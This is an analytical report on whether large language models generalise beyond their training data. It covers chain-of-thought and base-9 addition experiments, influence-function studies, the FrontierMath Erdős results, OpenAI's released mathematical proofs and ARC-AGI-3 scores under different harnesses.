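In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test on chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Their problems used short strings of letters and two operations. One replaces each letter with the letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applied two operations in a row, and the model had to write the intermediate string and the answer.

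| What the model trained on | Whole solution correct |
|---|---|
| The same combinations as in the test | 100% |
| Both operations, but in other combinations | 0.01% |
| Only one of the two operations in the test | 0% |
| Neither of the operations in the test | 0% |

The new-combination result comes from models trained on three of the four possible pairs of operations and tested on the fourth. The written steps were correct every time, but the final answer was almost always wrong. One test pair was to move the first letter to the end twice. In training, whenever this operation came first, the alphabet shift came second, so the model could produce the right answer without using the second instruction. Zhao and colleagues likewise think the model followed the most similar pattern from training.

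In another test, the model was trained to apply the two operations in one order and then had to apply them in the reverse order. Its final answers were all correct, but its intermediate steps were all wrong. The order doesn't affect the final answer, only the intermediate step. For example, ABCD becomes OPQN in both orders, but the intermediate string is NOPQ in one and BCDA in the other. The model apparently kept using the order from training. This is good evidence that written steps can fail to follow the instructions even when the answer is correct.

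Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning works on or near the training distribution and breaks down under moderate shifts. Models trained on four-letter strings, for example, also failed on strings of three or five letters. The researchers support their view with a bound similar to the one above, but it can't explain these results. In every row of the table except the first, the test combinations never occur in training, so TV is 1 and the bound allows any outcome. (As stated, the bound also leaves out the term for the number of candidate models, so it applies to a model fixed in advance rather than one chosen by training.)

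Zhao and colleagues varied model size from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters and saw similar behaviour throughout. They also finetuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-14B on the letter problems and report the same trends. These results partly answer the objection that the models were too small to be good evidence about leading systems, though all of them are still far smaller than those systems.

The narrowness of the training is a more serious problem. A model that has seen only three pairs of operations has had little reason to learn that operations can be combined freely, and far less than a model trained on millions of programs. Finetuning larger models doesn't avoid this problem, because it again teaches them a few fixed pairs. Before finetuning, they gave random answers to these problems, which suggests they couldn't tell what the operations were. A better test would explain the two operations in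 words to a model with broad training and ask it to combine them.

The failure was also easy to repair. A model quickly learned the missing kind of problem when the researchers finetuned it on data that was only about 0.015% such problems.

### Addition in base 9

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues tested broadly trained models on familiar tasks with changed rules. One example is addition in base 9, where a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. The sum 15 + 27 is 42 in base 10 but 43 in base 9, because 5 + 7 is one nine and three left over. A model that has learned addition as a general procedure should need to change only the number at which it carries.

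They gave GPT-4 additions of two-digit numbers and asked it to think step by step. This table shows its accuracy by the number of worked examples in the prompt:

| Base | No examples | 1 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 97.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 48.1% | 79.7% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 56.5% | 25.7% | 68.4% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 49.1% | 70.6% | 88.7% |

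GPT-4 could mostly interpret the other bases. When asked for the next number in base 9, it was right 90% of the time, so its low score on additions was mainly a failure to carry out the procedure. Without examples, it did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. This suggests that exposure during training mattered more than similarity to ordinary arithmetic.

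Wu and colleagues also see a sign of memorisation in longer sums. With four-digit numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell to 83.4% in base 10 and 14.6% in base 9. But a constant chance of error per digit would explain most of the steeper fall in base 9, since doubling the length from two digits to four would square the accuracy (0.386² = 0.149). GPT-4 is also unlikely to have memorised most of the sums in base 10, because there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. It is more likely to have learned a procedure that was much more reliable in base 10.

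The other tasks showed similar gaps. When the researchers described a version of Python in which lists start at position 1 instead of 0, GPT-4's success rate fell from 82.5% to 40.5% on the 53 HumanEval problems where this mattered most. When they swapped the starting squares of knights and bishops in chess, its accuracy at judging whether an opening was legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

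On most tasks the models still did better than chance under the changed rules, and models that did well under the normal rules tended to do well under the changed ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist. They acknowledge that the changed tasks may be slightly harder (sums in base 9 have more digits on average) and that the models may have seen some of them before.

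### Newer tests with unusual rules

These results come from 2023, so they don't show how current models add in base 9. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) includes the same bases in a broader set of tests. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests unfamiliar rules using esoteric programming languages, which people design as jokes or puzzles. It gave five leading models 80 problems in five of these languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python or JavaScript, but scores in the esoteric languages were between 0% and 11%.

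The gap is too large to be chance, but unfamiliarity is only one possible cause. Sharma and Chopra point out that each of the five languages can express any algorithm, but that doesn't make them equally easy to use. Brainfuck, one of the five, has only eight commands and none for multiplying two numbers, so an experienced Python programmer who had just learned its rules would also struggle. A fairer comparison would use an invented language about as convenient as Python.

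Tools may also matter a great deal. According to *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, coding agents adapt to unfamiliar languages through metaprogramming, which means writing programs that produce or transform other programs. A human programmer might do the same by writing a translator from a familiar language. This should count as success if the claim is about what a system can do in an unfamiliar setting, but it is weaker evidence that the model has learned to think in the new language.

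### Which documents teach a model to calculate a slope?

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, approached the problem from the training data. They wanted to know which documents had made a model more likely to give its answer. Retraining the model without each document would be far too expensive, so they estimated the effect of a document x with the formula

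I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

Here θ is the model's parameters, f is the log-probability of the answer, L is the loss on the document, and H describes the curvature of the training loss. The last two factors, with the minus sign, estimate how the parameters would move if x had slightly more weight in training. The first factor converts that movement into a change in f.

The researchers gave 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics questions to each of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each question, they ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the model's response and looked for the answer in the top 500.

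| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematics questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

Documents that influenced a model's answer to one mathematics question also tended to influence its answers to questions of the same type with different numbers. Many of these documents showed a solution method. For example, some questions asked for the slope of a line through two points, which is (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). For 16 of 20 such questions in the smaller model and all 20 in the larger one, the 100 most influential documents included some with this formula or code for it.

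Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models combine methods from many documents rather than simply retrieving answers. The main weakness is that they searched only a sample of the pretraining data, so they may have missed rare documents that contain the answers. They think this is unlikely, partly because some of the answers and intermediate steps did appear in the sample but ranked low. They also left out the finetuning data, and chose types of mathematics question that the models already got right at least 80% of the time.

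The finding supports a claim about generalising to new items but not to new skills, because the models applied a method from the training data to new numbers. A program that calculates the slope for any two points is enough to solve every slope question, so Spiesberger and colleagues could count it as a semantic duplicate of each one, while Ruis and colleagues treat learning from the same program as generalisation. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the model has learned a reusable method that covers everything in the test.

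### Could developers bring every useful task into training?

If models do well on tasks they were trained on, developers could train them on all the common tasks people need, instead of aiming only for generalisation beyond the training distribution. Spiesberger and colleagues treat this as a fundamental objection to their own project, and cite the AI researcher François Chollet, among others, for the idea. On this view, the usefulness of current models might show that shallow generalisation is good enough in practice.

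The experiments above give this view some support. A tiny share of new data repaired the failure on letter operations, and 16 examples raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 39% to 88%. If models need this little data to handle such cases, it may not matter much that they can't generalise to them unaided.

Spiesberger and colleagues accept the objection but make two replies. One is that developers should then say openly that they have departed from empirical risk minimisation. A test score then no longer estimates performance on problems kept apart from training, and readers shouldn't treat it as if it did. This reply is convincing, and developers would lose little by following it.

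Their other reply is that even perfect interpolation may not be equivalent in practice to generalising out of distribution. They cite Balestriero and colleagues, whose paper gives this limited support. Its geometric result suggests that no corpus can surround every new problem with training examples. But the paper also found that models do well on points outside the convex hull of their training data, so this lack of coverage need not cause failure.

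If a developer trains a model on 1,000 separate skills, there are still 499,500 possible pairs of those skills and about 166 million sets of three. Nobody can write examples for all of these, so training on individual skills is enough only if models can combine skills they learned separately, which is itself a form of generalisation beyond the training examples. Some tasks also can't be in the training data because they don't exist yet, such as applying a tax rule that parliament passes next year. How much these gaps matter depends on how many valuable tasks are truly new and how many are familiar ones with new details.

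### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, also distinguishes a system's skill at a task from how efficiently it learns new skills. With enough practice data, a developer can train a system to do well at almost any task, so a high score alone is weak evidence of how the system would cope with something new. To judge efficiency, a tester has to know how much practice the system needed.

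GPT-4 reached 97.3% accuracy on base 8 addition with one example and 99.9% with 16. On base 9 addition, it reached 85.8% with eight examples and 88.4% with 16. But it had probably met far more of base 8 in pretraining, and that practice should count alongside the examples, so these scores don't show that it learns base 8 more efficiently.

A measure of how efficiently a model learns a task has to account for its earlier training on similar tasks as well as the number of examples in the prompt. If the training corpus is unpublished, nobody outside the company can say what that training included. A tester can only make it less likely to help, by inventing tasks with new rules or choosing problems that nobody has solved.

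## How do the strongest models do on problems with no published answer?

If nobody has solved a problem, no copy of its solution can be in a model's training data. Ordinary test items lack this protection, because their writers had answers that may have leaked, and even new competition problems sometimes have near copies online. A game with secret rules offers similar protection, since the model has to discover the rules while it plays.

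Even when a problem has no published answer, the training data can contain the methods needed to solve it, partial results, and solutions to closely related problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum of solutions, citing a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao. At one end, the full solution is in the literature and the model reproduces it. Towards the other end, the model applies or recombines known techniques, which can be legitimate research. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that it can be hard to judge where a solution falls on this spectrum.

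Tao also complains that people announce successes but not failures, so readers don't learn how many problems a model tried.

### Ten "solved" problems that already had solutions

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on the website erdosproblems.com. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, as SiliconANGLE (2026) recounts. In fact, GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers that Bloom had missed. According to Rambler's *OpenAI раскритиковали за ложный анонс математического прорыва*, a Russian news report, Bloom replied that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution.

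Finding a forgotten paper is useful to mathematicians, but it is evidence of skill at searching the literature, not at solving problems. The mistake was also easy to discover because GPT-5 had pointed to the papers. If a model reproduced an obscure proof from its training data without naming the source, someone would have to find the original independently to learn that it wasn't new. Checking the proof by computer wouldn't help, because that only tests whether it is correct.

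This risk is greatest for problems that few people have studied. Adamczewski and Bloom say that many of the Erdős problems solved by AI were obscure and had been forgotten by mathematicians until the website made them popular. They also say that the solutions to these problems were simple modifications of well-known techniques. They make an exception for three famous problems, including the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026.

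Even the number of solved problems can be uncertain. In another 2026 study, researchers ran a proof-searching system on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. The nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which Adamczewski and Bloom count as unambiguously resolved.

### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

To get clearer evidence, the research organisation Epoch AI asked Bloom to choose the most interesting and difficult of the 652 Erdős problems that were still open in August 2026. His list of 68 conjectures became the benchmark FrontierMath Erdős. A human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Most had received much attention in recent decades, so an overlooked solution is much less likely than it was in 2025.

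Each conjecture is a statement in Lean, a proof-checking language, and a model must prove either the statement or its negation. A model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access but can consult 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, and it resolved three more. The table combines all of Astra's attempts at these five problems:

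| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74: colouring graphs that are almost bipartite | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126: primes that divide sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1: sets whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548: trees inside graphs with many edges | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
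| 571: how many edges a graph can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Only problems 74 and 126 count towards the official score. Astra also disproved problem 1 in the official run, but only because Adamczewski and Bloom had measured its spending at another model's lower prices. They excluded this result because it cost $405 at Astra's actual prices.

### What these solutions rule out

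Problem 126 concerns n different whole numbers and the primes that divide at least one sum of two of them. For 1, 2 and 3, the sums are 3, 4 and 5, so the primes are 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán proved in 1934 that the number of primes grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős later asked whether it must grow faster. Astra proved that it grows at least as fast as √n. When n is a million, log n is about 14 and √n is 1,000, though both bounds also involve constant factors.

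Astra is very unlikely to have recalled a published solution. Nobody had published one by August 2026, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, gives June 2026 as the latest training cutoff of any model tested. Astra's four proofs also use three distinct arguments, which show growth of at least n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2). A model repeating a memorised proof would be more likely to give the same one each time.

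The results don't rule out help from closely related published work. All three arguments for problem 126 use elementary methods, and mathematicians had already solved many special cases of problem 571. Bloom considers Astra's proof of 571 the most difficult of the five and says it will take time to understand how it relates to the earlier work. The papers that Epoch supplied may not have mattered much, because models did no better with supplied papers than without them on another set of open conjectures. But the models had probably already trained on many of these papers.

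The difference between two solutions and none could be due to chance. If Astra and one other model had the same ability and solved two problems between them, Astra would have solved both about a quarter of the time. But Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every repeated attempt, which makes chance a much less likely explanation. The other models had only one attempt at each problem.

### How the number of attempts changes the result

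Counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded would give a score of 7% (5 of 68). But a model that solves a problem in a third of its attempts has a 70% chance of solving it at least once in three attempts (1 − (2/3)³ = 0.70), so Adamczewski and Bloom exclude the extra attempts from Astra's score.

Including the failures also raises the cost per solution. The two official solutions cost $218 and $247, but the whole run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems. A larger budget helped with some problems and not with others. Adamczewski and Bloom made two to five attempts at each of 56 of the unsolved conjectures, 172 in total, and none succeeded.

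A score of 3% doesn't mean that Astra can solve 3% of open problems in general, because Bloom chose particularly difficult ones. The score may also understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model could find a correct argument and still run out of money before completing the Lean proof. An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in an 18-page proof, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Most of those lines were needed to prove a known result that Lean's library lacked.

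The First Proof project gives an idea of how much the choice of problems matters. It uses questions that mathematicians have already solved in their own research, with short proofs that they have not published. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in its second round, at least one of four AI systems received a passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems. Any single system may have solved fewer. Recall is unlikely here too, provided that the mathematicians kept their proofs private.

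By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of Bloom's 68 problems, many of them in a large release of proofs by OpenAI. Epoch plans to remove problems solved before a later model's training cutoff and compare models on the rest. A later model might still solve one of the remaining problems by adapting a published solution to a related one. For example, seven of the 68 concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers whose pairs all have different sums. Adamczewski and Bloom say that one new insight could conceivably answer all seven, though this would surprise them.

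### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI published the proofs on 6 October 2026 with a short statement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. An unreleased model had written 722 manuscripts, which OpenAI grouped into 372 families of related results. A family may contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs.

Most of the release has still not been fully checked. As of late November, about 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts and repaired others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some of the proofs without Lean versions to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

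Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) traces the three withdrawals to a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Other results also depend on one another. The claimed solution to Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if any given equation has a solution in fractions, relies on two other unconfirmed results from the same release. The number of manuscripts therefore overstates the number of independent successes.

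Outside checking is slow because few people can assess any one result. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts connected with his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof.

### From 4,000 problems to 372

OpenAI posed the model about 4,000 problems, and the 372 results amount to about 9% of that number. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that the results are therefore a selection, and that the rate is much lower than the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. OpenAI claims full solutions for only 63% of the 372, or about 234, which lowers the rate to 6%.

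The 6% rate isn't directly comparable with Astra's 3% on Bloom's list because the problems were different, OpenAI used a newer model, and most of its proofs didn't have to pass Lean to count.

OpenAI says that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. If the failed problems took as long as the successful ones, the total was about 32 hours of thinking per result (3 × 4,000/372). OpenAI told journalists that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but Sutherland regards this as unverified until others can use the model (Engadget, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results.

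It is also unclear who chose the problems. Some are so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians doubt anyone at OpenAI thought of them and suspect the model posed them itself. If so, it could have favoured questions it could already answer, and its success rate on them would be a poor guide to how it does on problems set by people. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Bloom's list avoids this difficulty because he chose it before the test and Epoch reported every result.

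### What a Lean proof settles

Lean can verify that a proof is correct for a given formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original problem. If the formal statement leaves out one condition, the conjecture may become false for a trivial reason, and a model could then "disprove" it without doing any interesting mathematics.

Such mistakes are common. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) reports that AI audits found mistakes in 11 of 50 theorems that researchers had translated into Lean by hand and reviewed. It also reports that Formal Conjectures, a library of 3,604 formal statements, had received 511 corrections by October 2026. Epoch took 50 of its 68 statements from this library. A mistake is less likely in the five that Astra resolved, because Bloom has since studied the arguments and written informal accounts of them.

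A Lean proof may also differ from the paper that accompanies it. OpenAI had announced in September that the same model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize problem about the equations of fluid motion. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and colleagues found that the Lean proof and the paper don't correspond, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably solves the problem. But checking that version in Lean doesn't show that the argument in the paper, which mathematicians have been trying to follow, is correct.

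In one of the best-supported results in the October release, the model proved that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread, and the Riemann hypothesis implies that none has a real part above 1/2. Before this, nobody had ruled out zeros in a strip of any fixed width. Leech and colleagues note that the Lean statement is only nine lines long and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so there is little room for a misstatement. An outside check has reproduced the verification.

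The model can't have recalled this result, because nobody had proved it before. But the paper describes the proof's contribution as making two existing methods compatible, so the proof builds on closely related work. It may also have required a very large search. OpenAI says the result didn't come from its standard procedure, which Leech and colleagues take to mean that it needed far more than three hours of computing.

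OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One is a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, is mathematically well defined. The proof can't be assessed yet because OpenAI is withholding it while a committee of five physicists considers it.

### Close relatives and unpublished work

Lean doesn't check whether a result is new, so experts have to search the literature. They have found work closely related to several AI results. In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten advances and said there had been no progress on the problems' main results for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting proofs used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

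*What the Machine Invented* (2026) compares some of the most prominent results in the October release with earlier work. At least four are close to work that predates the release. One, on Borsuk's problem in geometry, is close to a GitHub note about the 63-dimensional case, and another follows an AI-written note from December 2025. This doesn't prove that the model used the earlier work or that the new results add nothing. The comparison is provisional and covers only part of the release. There seems to be no full count of how many AI solutions, to Erdős problems or others, were already in the literature.

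An unpublished solution can also leak if researchers discuss their work with a company's model. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians working on the Navier–Stokes problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. The dispute raises the question of whether researchers can safely use these companies' tools for unpublished work, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

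### Unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3

When a model fails to solve an open problem, the problem may simply be too hard for anyone. ARC-AGI-3, the third generation of Chollet's puzzles, avoids this drawback by using games that people can solve. Each game is a small, turn-based environment with no instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a solution. The score depends partly on how many actions the player takes, so trying everything at random is a poor strategy.

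When ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the series, released the benchmark in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, and 99.9% on another. These are its scores at each level of reasoning effort, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
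|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compresses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. The games and the model are the same in both setups, so contamination can't explain the gap. Astra evidently does much worse when it has to rely on its notes.

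Each headline figure is the best score from six settings. The choice of setting makes little difference on the adapter, where every score is at least 96.7%, but the standard score ranges from 17.5% to 62.7%.

ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, while the adapter measures what Astra can do with features that OpenAI designed for it. Comparing scores across the two harnesses exaggerates progress. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI had reported in July that the same two features tripled Sol's score.

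### What the private games protect against

ARC Prize measured both Astra scores on games in its semi-private set. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), its report on the 2025 competition, says that ARC Prize announces record scores only on semi-private and private tasks, to reduce the risk of overfitting and data contamination. The report describes the fully private set as "theoretically free from leakage". The semi-private set is less protected, because testing a closed model means sending the games to the company's servers.

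If the games didn't leak, Astra can't have memorised their solutions. Its notes are also evidence that it was working the games out rather than reciting known solutions. They record the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and the moves it planned, in a compact notation that it devised for each game.

Developers can train a model on similar games even if the test games are private. ARC Prize has published some of its games for anyone to play, and developers had about six months to study them and create more between the benchmark's release and Astra's. ARC Prize doesn't discuss in its report on Astra whether OpenAI did this. So the result is good evidence that Astra can handle new games of this kind, but weaker evidence that it could learn a very different kind of game equally well.

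The same uncertainty affects the comparison with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for puzzle skill, and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, so it is unlikely to have succeeded by blind trial and error within the games. But the measure doesn't count any practice on similar games before the test.

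ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and an action always has the same effect in the same situation. A model that masters them may still struggle where the rules change or nobody has defined what counts as success.
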